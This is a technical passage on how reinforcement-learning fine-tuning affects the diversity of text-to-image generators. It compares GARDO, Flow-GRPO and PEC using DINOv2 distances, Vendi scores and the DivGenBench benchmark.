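An image that beats 90% of the batch on the proxy, 30% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward has an uncertainty of 0.65. The penalty applies to the image if this value is among the highest. Training never maximizes the two auxiliary scores, but it restrains images that do unexpectedly badly on them, which should help keep both scores up. *GARDO* nevertheless lists these scores among its unseen metrics.

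In GARDO's GenEval run, both auxiliary scores ended above the base model's. PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3 are cleaner checks because they had no part in the training. CLIPScore rose from 28.2 to 29.4, PickScore was nearly unchanged at 22.34, and HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 9.27. The run would meet the formal definition of reward hacking if HPSv3 were taken as the true reward, though HPSv3 fell much more without a penalty.

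### What other groups found when they ran GARDO

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, compared GARDO with their own method, mostly on FLUX.1-dev. They computed the mean cosine distance with DINOv2, an earlier version of the encoder, and their rerun of GARDO also used DINOv2 for its diversity factor. They added a measure that GARDO does not train on, the log geometric mean distance (LGMD):

$$\text{LGMD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \log\frac{\|\varphi(x_i) - \varphi(x_j)\|}{\sqrt{m}}$$

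Here $\varphi(x)$ is the image in the compressed form these generators use to build pictures, written as a list of $m$ numbers. Very small distances sharply lower a geometric mean. With the distances from the cat example, the geometric mean would be 0.19 for the two pairs of near-copies and 0.41 for the evenly spread images, so it detects the duplicates that an ordinary mean misses.

| Generator and training reward | DINOv2 distance: base | Flow-GRPO | GARDO | LGMD: base | Flow-GRPO | GARDO |
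|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.211 | 0.201 | 0.238 | −0.031 | −0.092 | 0.012 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 0.215 | 0.208 | 0.228 | −0.040 | −0.092 | 0.064 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.212 | −0.056 | −0.107 | −0.060 |
| FLUX.1-dev, three preference scorers | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.209 | −0.056 | −0.102 | −0.184 |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 0.213 | 0.195 | 0.227 | −0.061 | −0.123 | 0.072 |

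On GenEval and text rendering, GARDO scores higher than the base model on both measures, which supports the original result with a measure that GARDO had not optimized. Comparing LGMD with the base model's value is more useful than checking whether it is negative. Li and colleagues interpret a negative LGMD as a sign of collapse, but both base models have negative values before any reinforcement learning.

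Training FLUX.1-dev on three preference scorers at once gave a different result. GARDO was more diverse than Flow-GRPO by the DINOv2 distance, 0.209 against 0.199, but less diverse by LGMD, −0.184 against −0.102. GARDO was trained on the DINOv2 distance, the measure that gave it the better result. The two measures could disagree if GARDO produced more near-duplicates alongside a few very different images, although LGMD also responds to changes in low-level detail that DINOv2 may ignore. The unchanged FLUX.1-dev model scores from 0.211 to 0.221 on the DINOv2 distance, so a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence of a difference.

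Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, found far larger losses when they trained SD3.5-M on PickScore. They made 40 images for each of 40 prompts and measured diversity with CLIP vectors and with DreamSim, an encoder that combines CLIP and DINO features and is tuned on human judgments of similarity.

| SD3.5-M trained on PickScore | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity |
|---|---|---|
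| Base model | 0.647 | 0.213 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.097 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.109 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 0.118 |

GARDO again kept more diversity than ordinary GRPO, but it lost 31% of the base model's diversity by DreamSim and 45% by CLIP. With HPSv2 as the reward, it lost 37% by DreamSim and 31% by CLIP. In *TMPO*, training the same base model with GARDO on the same reward had increased its diversity.

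The choice of encoder probably explains only part of this disagreement. Flow-GRPO lost 8% of its DINOv2 diversity on SD3.5-M in *TMPO*, while GRPO with a KL penalty lost 38% by DreamSim in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*. The training must also have differed a good deal. For example, the penalty's weight was 0.03 in *TMPO* and 0.001 in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*. Both groups were also proposing rival methods and may have tuned GARDO less carefully than its inventors did. The studies agree that GARDO preserves more variety than ordinary GRPO in most settings, but whether it preserves all of the variety seems to depend on the reward, the settings and the encoder.

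*Beyond the Dirac Delta* also rewards diversity during training, using DreamSim. It handles the resulting overlap between training and evaluation well: it states that DreamSim is a training signal and so reports three other diversity measures. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise pairs DINOv2 distance with a test for near-duplicates, and gives every method the same prompts and seeds.

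### Why a gain over the base model is hard to interpret

The feature distances between a generator's images can rise because the images show more kinds of scene, or because more of them are defective in different ways. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that outputs random noise and scores high on diversity because no two noise images are alike. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* caps its diversity reward because noisy, low-quality images can earn exaggerated values.

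Distances can also fall because the generator has improved. Suppose that a share $q$ of its images are failures, such as pictures with a missing object. Let the average distance be $a$ between two good images, $b$ between a good image and a failure, and $c$ between two failures. The expected mean distance is then

$$D = (1-q)^2 a + 2q(1-q)\, b + q^2 c$$

With illustrative values of $a = 0.18$, $b = 0.30$, $c = 0.35$ and $q = 0.3$, $D$ is 0.246. If training removes every failure and leaves the good images exactly as varied as before, $D$ falls to 0.18. Measured diversity drops by 27%, even though users lose only failed images.

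The base model's 21.84 includes whatever variety comes from its mistakes, so it is not an ideal for trained generators to match. GARDO's 24.95 could mean that it makes more kinds of good picture, which fits the rise in CLIPScore. But the fall in HPSv3 suggests that some of the extra distance may come from defects.

A real gain in diversity over the base model is at least possible. He and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane that form several clusters, where it is easy to check which clusters the model covers. The reference model gave one high-reward cluster a tenth of the probability density of the others. GARDO found all the high-reward clusters, including that one, while an ordinary method with a small KL penalty collapsed. Coverage can't be checked this way for a prompt such as "a cat", because nobody can list its clusters.

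A better comparison measures distances only among successful images. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for pictures of abstract concepts, computes the mean pairwise distance among images that pass its checks, for groups with at least two such images. It also reports the unfiltered figure. For GARDO, one could use GenEval's prompts and rules to select the correct images, then compare their distances before and after training. Four images per prompt would be too few, since the base model would get only about 2.5 right on average. The rules would also accept images with spoiled backgrounds, so the filter should include a quality check.

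Even good images can be far apart in feature space but repeat the same idea, which *ACVA-Bench* calls pseudo-diversity. The benchmark has a model describe the central visual metaphor of each image and measures how much the descriptions differ.

### A reference model that keeps moving

GARDO's KL penalty measures distance from a reference that is updated during training, so it does not hold the generator near the base model. Whenever the KL loss exceeds $10^{-4}$, or after 100 training steps at the latest, GARDO makes the current generator the new reference, which returns the loss to zero. A run of 2,000 steps includes about 20 or more of these resets.

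The formula for the optimal distribution under a KL penalty gives an idea of the possible effect. If training reached that optimum before every reset, each new reference would already include the previous round's preference for high rewards. Starting from the base model $\pi_0$, the result after $K$ rounds would be

$$p_K(x) \ \propto\ \pi_0(x)\, e^{K\tilde{R}(x)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum of a single run with penalty weight $\beta/K$. Twenty rounds at 0.04 would allow as much concentration on high-reward images as one run at 0.002. The formula describes a limiting case, because real training does not get near the optimum in 100 steps and GARDO penalizes only some of the images. But it shows why the resets matter for variety. If the generator loses variety between two resets, the new reference lacks it too, and the penalty no longer pushes the generator to recover it.

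The resets are meant to speed up training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses them for language models because the KL term increasingly dominates the loss during long training and the updates shrink. He and colleagues show the drawback of a fixed reference by training generators to draw one to nine objects. After 2,000 steps, accuracy on the trained counts was 0.41 with a fixed penalty of 0.04 and 0.77 with either GARDO or no penalty. On prompts for ten objects, which the base model almost never got right, the scores were 0.09 with the fixed penalty, 0.28 without one and 0.38 with GARDO.

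Other sources favor a fixed reference model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning failures, says that refreshing the reference about every 100 steps is safe only for algorithms designed around it. When the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, the guide recommends keeping it fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) uses the original image generator as its reference to prevent drift, though a large penalty can slow learning.

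GARDO was designed around resets, but its resistance to drift has to come from the selective penalty and the diversity factor, and the evidence for those two stops at 2,000 steps. The KL loss that He and colleagues plot during training doesn't show total drift from the original base model, because it restarts at every reset. Testing a longer run would require measuring that drift separately, along with diversity at regular intervals.

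## Perceptual entropy: variety falls while every quality score rises

The feature distances in *GARDO* are hard to interpret on their own, because a mean distance of 0.2 can't be converted into a number of different pictures. The Vendi score is meant to provide that number. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure how training on PickScore changes the variety of FLUX.1-dev's images. Variety fell in all four feature spaces, while all six quality scores rose.

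### An effective number of images

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts a diversity measure from ecology. Ecologists measure a forest's diversity by taking the exponential of the entropy of its species distribution. Ten equally common species give a score of 10, and the score falls towards 1 as one species becomes dominant. Images aren't sorted into species, so the Vendi score uses the similarities between images instead.

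Let $K$ be a table of similarities between $n$ images, in which $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ and each image has similarity 1 with itself. The usual choice is the cosine similarity of their feature vectors. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of the species' shares:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

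If all $n$ images are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. The score rises to $n$ when the images have no similarity at all, because every eigenvalue is then $1/n$.

Suppose there are four images and every pair has similarity $s$. One eigenvalue is then $(1+3s)/4$ and the other three are $(1-s)/4$. With $s = 0.9$ they are 0.925 and three times 0.025, which gives

$$\text{VS} = e^{0.072 + 0.277} \approx 1.42$$

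With $s = 0.5$, the eigenvalues are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, and the score is $e^{0.294+0.780} \approx 2.93$. The four images count as 1.42 different images in the first case and as 2.93 in the second.

The Vendi score can also distinguish sets that have the same mean pairwise distance. Both sets of cat pictures in the previous section had a mean distance of 0.407. The two pairs of near-copies have a Vendi score of 1.95, close to the two pictures a user would count, and the four evenly spread pictures have a score of 2.59. Mean distance also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a large set contains equal numbers of copies of 2, 4 or 8 completely dissimilar pictures, the mean distance is about 0.50, 0.75 or 0.88, while the Vendi score equals the number of different pictures.

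Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 diversity measures on datasets whose diversity they controlled by varying the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, and how different the categories were from each other. The Vendi score ranked the datasets by diversity more accurately than mean pairwise distance in all three cases, for both simulated vectors and Wikipedia sentences. They recommend against using mean pairwise distance at all. Graph entropy did slightly better than the Vendi score overall. The study did not test images.

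The Vendi score depends on the number of images scored. When every pair of images has a similarity of 0.5, a set of four scores 2.93 and a set of thirty scores 10.2. Liu and colleagues therefore used the same number of images for every method they compared in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*. The score doesn't measure image quality, so Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting it alongside a quality metric.

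### Six quality scores and six measures of variety

Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on 37,523 Pick-a-Pic prompts, using PickScore as the reward. They generated 30 images for each of 400 test prompts, or 12,000 per method. The results below are from the November 2026 revision of their paper, which first appeared in May. PickScore is on a scale 100 times smaller than in the earlier tables.

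| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (training reward) | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| Aesthetic, version 2.5 | 5.837 | 6.305 | 5.998 |
| ImageReward | 1.089 | 1.375 | 1.289 |
| CLIP score | 0.388 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.312 | 0.337 | 0.323 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.540 | 3.738 | 3.582 |
| Vendi score, DINO features | 27.05 | 16.91 | 25.42 |
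| Vendi score, CLIP features | 13.45 | 7.18 | 12.32 |
| Vendi score, ImageReward features | 5.73 | 2.39 | 4.99 |
| Vendi score, PickScore features | 1.47 | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| Variance, DINO features | 104.76 | 84.17 | 101.11 |
| Variance, CLIP features | 1.11 | 0.81 | 1.08 |

Without the penalty, every quality score rises and every measure of variety falls. The Vendi score drops by 37% in DINO features and by 47% in CLIP features. A paper that reported only the top half of this table could claim an improvement on five held-out scorers without revealing the loss of variety.

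ImageReward's average score rose from 1.089 to 1.375, while the Vendi score computed from the same network's features fell by 58%. The features therefore contained clear evidence of a loss of diversity that the average score does not reflect. Anyone who already runs ImageReward or a CLIP-based scorer on several images per prompt could keep the feature vectors and measure diversity with almost no extra computation.

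With the KL penalty, the generator's Vendi score fell by 6% in DINO features, 8% in CLIP features, 13% in ImageReward features and 18% in PickScore features. This offers some support for the claim in *Flow-GRPO* that the penalty preserves diversity, but it is not a direct replication. Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with a penalty weight of 0.001, whereas *Flow-GRPO* trained SD3.5-M with a weight of 0.01 for PickScore.

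The weight alone does not determine how much variety remains. The penalized PickScore run in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* used the same weight but lost about half of its diversity in CLIP features, compared with 8% here. That study used a different base model and a different diversity measure, but the gap is too wide for the measure alone to explain. Training length and update strength probably matter as much as the nominal weight.

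The penalized run also gained less reward. Its PickScore rose by 0.007, which is 41% of the unpenalized gain. If variety fell in proportion to the gain in reward, the run would have lost about 15% of its Vendi score in DINO features, but it lost only 6%. This suggests the penalty did more than slow training. But the loss may not be proportional, since a generator could improve early on while losing little variety, then lose most of its variety later. The paper gives no diversity figures for an unpenalized checkpoint with the same reward.

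All of this evidence comes from one base model and one reward. Tan and colleagues also trained SD3.5-M on the GenEval rules, where their method scored 0.97 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.95. They report only GenEval scores for those models, so it is unknown whether their method preserved variety there.

### Scores outside the possible range

Some of the published Vendi scores appear to be computed for each prompt, but they are too high for that. Each prompt has 30 images, so its score can't exceed 30, yet one of the trained models scores 30.41 in DINO features, and SDXL, an older released generator, scores 32.4.

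The base model's 27.05 is also implausibly high for a single prompt. In *TMPO*, Li and colleagues found a mean DINOv2 distance of about 0.21 between FLUX.1-dev's images for one prompt, or a similarity of 0.79. Thirty images with that average similarity can have a Vendi score of at most about 3.3, reached when all pairs are equally similar. Tan and colleagues may have used a different version of DINO, but this seems unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

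The most likely explanation is that they computed each score over the images for many prompts together. Their description of the metrics does not specify this. If so, the figures mix two kinds of variety. In the ideal case where images for different prompts have no similarity, Friedman and Dieng's results imply

$$\text{VS}_{\text{all}} = P \times \big(\text{VS}_1 \times \text{VS}_2 \times \cdots \times \text{VS}_P\big)^{1/P}$$

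for $P$ prompts with equally many images, where $\text{VS}_p$ is the score for prompt $p$ alone. A loss of within-prompt diversity would then lower the overall score in proportion. But real images for different prompts do resemble each other, and the overall score also falls if they come to resemble each other more. A drop from 27.05 to 16.91 could reflect either change or both. To separate them, one would compute the score for each prompt, average the results, and report that figure next to the pooled one.

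No set of images can have a Vendi score below 1, because the entropy of a set of shares is never negative, so pooling does not explain the figure of 0.85 in PickScore features. The variants in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which give different weight to common and rare kinds of item, have the same minimum. Tan and colleagues presumably normalized these similarities in some other way, and the 0.85 should not be read as a number of images.

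The direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact figures. Feature variance, which is calculated without eigenvalues, also fell, by 20% in DINO features and 27% in CLIP features.

### Why the autoencoder's latent space looked unaffected

These generators build a picture in a compressed form called the latent, which an autoencoder turns into the final image. Variety can be measured in the latent space without another network. However, Tan and colleagues found that variance there stayed nearly constant during training, while it fell in both pixel space and the reward model's feature space.

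The quantity plotted may be part of the explanation. In the derivations, latent variance means the spread of a single denoising step around its expected result. The sampler fixes the amount of noise in each step in advance, so both this variance and the entropy of each step stay constant. If the curve shows this variance, it would be flat in any run, even one in which all the final images were the same.

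A simple process shows how the final variety can shrink while the noise per step stays constant. If we repeatedly multiply a number by 0.9 and add random noise with variance 1, the variance of the results approaches $1/(1-0.9^2) \approx 5.3$. If we multiply by 0.1 instead, it approaches about 1.0. Each step adds the same noise, but the stronger pull towards the center removes most of the accumulated differences. Training on a reward can similarly strengthen the pull towards a favored kind of picture.

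Distances between the latents of finished images are more informative. Li and colleagues measured these in *TMPO*, and their figures imply that the typical distance fell by about 5% when Flow-GRPO trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore. But latent distance is probably still a crude measure of variety, because latents must preserve fine detail, such as the exact position of each strand of hair, for the autoencoder to reconstruct the picture. Two portraits of the same face in the same pose can therefore be far apart in latent space. A network such as DINO discards much of that detail, so its vectors for the two portraits are close together.

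Tan and colleagues' remedy is to reward variation in a feature space. They call their quantity perceptual entropy. For a feature encoder $\phi$, it is approximately

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{perc}} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \phi(x_{t-1}) - \phi(m_t) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}\right] - C_t$$

where $m_t$ is the expected result of a denoising step, $x_{t-1}$ is the actual result after the sampler has added noise with variance $\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t$, and $C_t$ doesn't depend on the generator. The value is high when the noise in a step changes the encoder's output a great deal. Their main method, PEC, adds this quantity to the reward with a weight $\lambda$. A variant, PCVAE, first subtracts the corresponding quantity for the latent space. They trained versions of both with DINO and with PickScore's own encoder.

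Perceptual entropy describes how far the noise in a single step moves an image in feature space, whereas users care about how much finished images differ. The two should be related, because noise that changes the features in an early step often leads to a different finished image.

### When feature encoders disagree

The table below gives the change in Vendi score relative to the untrained FLUX.1-dev. For PEC and PCVAE, the brackets show the encoder used in training and the weight $\lambda$.

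| Method | PickScore reward | DINO features | CLIP features | ImageReward features | PickScore features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | −37% | −47% | −58% | −42% |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | −6% | −8% | −13% | −18% |
| PEC (PickScore, 0.05) | 0.240 | −3% | −20% | −15% | −3% |
| PEC (PickScore, 0.10) | 0.235 | +1% | −3% | +12% | +8% |
| PEC (DINO, 0.05) | 0.238 | −6% | −16% | −12% | −3% |
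| PEC (DINO, 0.10) | 0.233 | +12% | −2% | +24% | +11% |
| PCVAE (PickScore, 0.10) | 0.240 | +2% | −13% | +8% | +11% |
| PCVAE (DINO, 0.10) | 0.237 | +3% | −6% | +8% | +7% |

All four encoders show a large loss of variety for Flow-GRPO, but their results differ for the milder cases. PEC with PickScore features and $\lambda = 0.05$, which has the best overall score in the paper, lost 3% of the base model's variety when measured with DINO and 20% when measured with CLIP. Only the DINO figure would support a claim that diversity was preserved.

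Another method in the paper, Clip-Cov, blocks some of the updates that would narrow the generator's output. Tan and colleagues ran it once using latent-space probabilities to choose which updates to block, and once using PickScore features. The two resulting generators scored almost the same in CLIP features (10.17 and 10.08) but very differently in DINO features (17.73 and 25.21), so the choice appears to matter only when measured with DINO.

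Two diversity measures can move in opposite directions even in the same feature space. PCVAE with PickScore features and $\lambda = 0.10$ raised the variance of CLIP features from 1.11 to 1.22 but lowered their Vendi score from 13.45 to 11.69. This can happen if the images spread further apart along a few directions and vary less along the others. For example, a generator might alternate between two very different styles but produce fewer kinds of composition.

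Diversity rankings also depend on the encoder outside reinforcement learning. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports Vendi scores for three sets of 50,000 images. The third set was the most varied with Inception, an older image classifier (129.92, against 88.57 for the first), but the first was the most varied with CLIP (36.56, against 31.90 for the third). When the researchers scored each class of object separately, using 100 images per class, both encoders gave the same ranking of real photographs and the output of two generators. This is another reason to report scores for each prompt separately. The scores still differed by a factor of about two between encoders (6.04 and 13.74 for the real photographs), so Vendi scores from different encoders can't be compared.

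Human judgments don't single out one encoder as correct. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Google DeepMind researchers compared Vendi scores with people's choices of the more varied of two sets of eight images. The scores matched people's choices about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the encoders did not differ significantly. When people saw a large difference between the sets, agreement rose to about 80%, and encoders that received only the images did best. Inception detected near-copies well but did poorly when one attribute varied and another stayed the same, such as when the same animal appeared against different backgrounds.

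Flow-GRPO's losses of 37% to 58% are probably large enough for any of these encoders to detect. Differences of a few percent between two training methods are much less reliable, because an encoder may not capture the kind of variation that changed.

It therefore helps to choose an encoder that is sensitive to the kind of sameness researchers want to detect. Su and colleagues found that an encoder sensitive to writing style was useless for measuring how varied the topics of a text collection were, whichever diversity measure they used. Similarly, a diversity score based on an object-recognition encoder may be the highest possible for a generator that draws many kinds of building, even as its lighting and color become uniform.

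### Whether the regularizer inflates its own metric

PEC rewards variation in one encoder's features, and the evaluation uses the same encoder or a closely related one. As with GARDO, this could raise the test score without giving users more variety. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) adjusts the starting noise of a trained generator so that a set of images scores well on a chosen diversity measure. Changing the measure, for example from DINOv2 distance to color histograms, visibly changed the resulting images. Users preferred sets optimized for measures that score the whole set at once, such as the Vendi score, over sets optimized for average DINOv2 distance.

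Tan and colleagues ran four settings (PEC and PCVAE, each with two weights) with both the DINO and PickScore encoders, so their table allows a rough test of whether training with an encoder inflates the Vendi scores computed from its features. If it does, the DINO versions should score higher in DINO features, and the PickScore versions should score higher in PickScore features.

The results show little sign of this. The DINO version scored higher in DINO features in three of the four settings, but by only about 1% in two of them. In the third, PEC with $\lambda = 0.10$, it scored 30.41 against 27.22, but it also scored higher in the other three feature spaces, so it may have been the stronger regularizer. The PickScore version scored higher in PickScore features in only one setting. The Vendi score recovered least in CLIP features, even though CLIP is the encoder most closely related to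 PickScore's.

The test can't rule out changes that affect all the encoders at once, such as odd textures or occasional broken images. ImageReward's features are the most independent of the four, since neither version trained on them and the underlying network is not a CLIP model. But a network trained to predict preferences may place good and bad images far apart, so a 24% rise in its features could partly reflect less even quality.

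The fairest evidence for PEC comes from comparing it with KL-penalized Flow-GRPO at equal reward. With DINO features and $\lambda = 0.10$, PEC reached the same PickScore, 0.233. It scored higher on all six measures of variety and on four of the five held-out quality scores, and tied on the fifth, the CLIP score. Participants in a small user study also favored a version of PEC over unpenalized Flow-GRPO on diversity. The comparison with the KL penalty is still somewhat uneven, because the table includes eight versions of the new methods but only one weight for the penalty, and another weight might have given a better balance.

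### An overall score that depends on the company

Tan and colleagues summarize each method in one number. For each metric, they rescale a method's value $m$ using the lowest and highest values in the table:

$$z = \frac{m - m_{\min}}{m_{\max} - m_{\min}}$$

On each measure, $z$ is 0 for the worst method and 1 for the best. A method's quality score is its average $z$ over the six quality scores, its diversity score is its average over the six measures of variety, and its overall score is the mean of the two. Flow-GRPO gets 0.685 for quality and 0.047 for diversity, or 0.366 overall. The untrained FLUX.1-dev gets 0.000 for quality and 0.753 for diversity, or 0.376 overall.

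FLUX.1-dev's quality of 0.000 means only that it came last on every quality score in this table, where every other entry had been trained to raise one of those scores. The abstract contrasts Flow-GRPO's diversity of 0.047 with 0.989 for the best version of PEC, a ratio of about 21. The underlying Vendi scores in DINO features, 16.91 and 30.41, differ by a factor of only 1.8, so the 0.047 does not mean that Flow-GRPO lost nearly all of its variety.

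A method's score also changes when other methods enter or leave the table. The paper has one table of training methods and another that compares some of them with released generators. The same models appear in both with identical raw results:

| Model | Overall score among training methods | Overall score among released generators |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.376 | 0.442 |
| PCVAE (PickScore, 0.10) | 0.697 | 0.686 |
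| PEC (PickScore, 0.05) | 0.734 | 0.689 |
| PEC (PickScore, 0.10) | 0.713 | 0.702 |

The two versions of PEC swap ranks, although neither model has changed. The version with $\lambda = 0.05$ has better quality, and the version with $\lambda = 0.10$ has more variety. The released generators extend the range of the quality scores, which shrinks the quality gap between the two versions from 0.274 to 0.202. The diversity gap barely changes, from 0.232 to 0.227, and is now larger than the quality gap.

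The rescaling also makes the relative weight of each metric depend on which methods are compared. A gain of 0.024 in CLIP score counts as much as a gain of 0.575 in aesthetic score, because those are the largest differences among the training methods in the table. PickScore, the training reward, also counts towards quality. Measuring each change relative to the base model would avoid the dependence on other methods, but someone would still have to decide how much loss of variety a given gain in quality justifies.

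### Comparisons with released generators

In the second table, Qwen-Image, a recent generator trained with both preference tuning and reinforcement learning, has high quality (0.711) and very low diversity (0.045). Its Vendi score in DINO features is 16.6, close to that of FLUX.1-dev after Flow-GRPO. SDXL, which had neither, has the highest diversity in the table (0.937) and low quality (0.205). Tan and colleagues describe this as a clear trade-off between quality and diversity.

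The pattern suggests, but does not establish, that reinforcement learning also reduces variety in commercial-scale models. These generators differ in size, architecture, training images and captions, any of which could affect variety. Qwen-Image is also the only released model in the table known to have had reinforcement learning. HiDream-Dev is equally uniform, with a diversity of 0.039, but the table lists its tuning as unknown.

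The trade-off has exceptions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scores higher than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on both quality and diversity, and Kolors scores lower than Medium on both.

Tan and colleagues classify SD3.5-M as already tuned on preferences with direct preference optimization, and they do not know what tuning FLUX.1-dev received. If they are right, SD3.5-M, one of the two usual base models, may have lost some variety before the experiments began. A study that reports no loss of variety relative to SD3.5-M would then show only that reinforcement learning caused no further loss.

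## DivGenBench: measuring sameness across different prompts

Suppose training has made a generator give every picture golden light and a glossy finish. Two pictures of a fishing boat can still show different boats in different harbors, so the average distance between images for that prompt may hardly change. The loss of diversity becomes obvious only when someone compares the boats with pictures for other prompts, such as a charcoal sketch and a foggy street, and sees the same golden light in all of them.

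The law of total variance separates the two kinds of variety. Let $X$ be some property of an image, such as its brightness, and let $C$ be the prompt. Then

$$\text{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(X \mid C)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid C]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

The within-prompt part is the variance among images for each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The between-prompt part is the variance of the prompts' averages, which shrinks under across-prompt homogenization. The table gives an invented example with two prompts, two images per prompt, and brightness measured from 0 to 100.

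| | Brightness, "a cave" | Brightness, "a snowfield" | Within prompts | Between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10, 30 | 70, 90 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| After training | 40, 60 | 50, 70 | 100 | 25 | 125 |

The two caves differ in brightness by 20 points both before and after training, as do the two snowfields, so a within-prompt measure stays the same. But the total variance has fallen by 87.5%, because caves and snowfields are now almost equally bright.

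The same split works for feature vectors, with squared distance from the mean in place of ordinary variance. If the vectors have length 1, the expected cosine distance between two images for the same prompt equals the within-prompt part. The expected distance between images for two randomly chosen prompts equals the total, and subtracting the within-prompt part from it gives the between-prompt part. *GARDO* evaluated four images for each of 200 prompts, but averaged distances over only the 1,200 pairs of images that share a prompt, leaving out the 318,400 pairs that don't.

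### Prompts that require variety

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DivGenBench to measure this kind of sameness. They use the term preference mode collapse for a form of reward hacking in which a generator converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images, such as images that all share one style or are all overexposed. They attribute it to the reward model's biases, which training imposes on every image. One of their illustrations shows an oily, overworked image generated from a prompt for a baby penguin in the style of Minimalism. A person objects that the style is wrong, but the reward model gives the image a high score.

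DivGenBench has 3,200 prompts, an average of 800 for each of four dimensions. Each prompt contains explicit keywords for the attribute it tests. A generator that draws every hot air balloon in one style may simply have a strong default if the prompts don't specify a style, but if they name 27 different styles, it is failing to follow them.

| Dimension | What varies between prompts | Example | Tool that analyzes the images |
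|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 3 age groups, 6 ethnicities, 2 genders, 40 facial features | Elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows, wearing a necklace | ArcFace, a face-recognition network |
| Style | 27 art movements | Silver fire hydrant next to a sidewalk, in the style of Rococo | CSD, a network that encodes artistic style |
| Layout | 80 common objects, in groups of two to five | Three boats on a clean white background | Grounding DINO, an object detector |
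| Tone | 18 keywords for saturation, contrast and brightness | Ten children on a couch, dimly lit | Arithmetic on pixel values |

For identity, ArcFace turns each of $N$ generated faces into a vector $v_i$ of 512 numbers. The Identity Divergence Score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{IDS} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

Despite its name, a lower score means that the faces are more varied.

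For style, Artistic Style Coverage compares the generated images with real paintings from WikiArt, an online art collection. CSD finds the painting closest in style to each generated image, and a program counts how many different paintings come up. More images would turn up more paintings, so the program then estimates the number $s^*$ that would come up with unlimited images. If 800 images led to 400 different paintings, and every reachable painting were equally likely, the best estimate would be about 500. Dividing by the size of the collection gives the share of paintings that the generator can reach. The final score is

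$$\text{ASC} = \frac{s^*_{\text{generated}}/N_{\text{train}}}{s^*_{\text{real}}/N_{\text{train}}}$$

where $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of paintings in the collection and $s^*_{\text{real}}$ comes from repeating the procedure with a separate set of real paintings. A score of 1 would mean that the generated images reach as many paintings as real art does.

Layout works differently, because the Spatial Dispersion Index compares images made from the same prompt. Grounding DINO draws a box around each object, and an algorithm pairs the boxes in one image with those in another so that they overlap as much as possible. The similarity of two layouts $L_i$ and $L_p$ is

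$$\text{Sim}(L_i, L_p) = \frac{1}{\max(|L_i|, |L_p|)} \sum_{(j,l)} \text{IoU}(b_j, b_l)$$

where the sum runs over the paired boxes, and IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 1/3 if one of them moves sideways by half its width. The index is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of images for a prompt, averaged over the prompts.

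For tone, the Photographic Variance Score uses three numbers per image: the average saturation $s$, the average brightness $v$, and the contrast $c$, which is the standard deviation of the pixels in a grayscale copy. The score adds up how much each number varies across the images:

$$\text{PVS} = \text{std}(s) + \text{std}(v) + \text{std}(c)$$

In the cave example, the standard deviation of brightness would fall from 0.32 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score doesn't include hue, so it would not change if a generator tinted every image orange but kept the same range of saturation, brightness and contrast.

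The layout score measures diversity only among images for the same prompt. The identity, style and tone scores pool images for different prompts, so they respond to the total variance. A fall in one of these scores could come from lower variance between prompts, within prompts or both.

### Flow-GRPO trained on HPSv2.1

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 300 steps with Flow-GRPO, first with HPSv2.1 as the only reward and then with HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score together. The last column of the table shows their own method, D2-Align, with HPSv2.1 as the only reward. Q-Align is another model that scores image quality.

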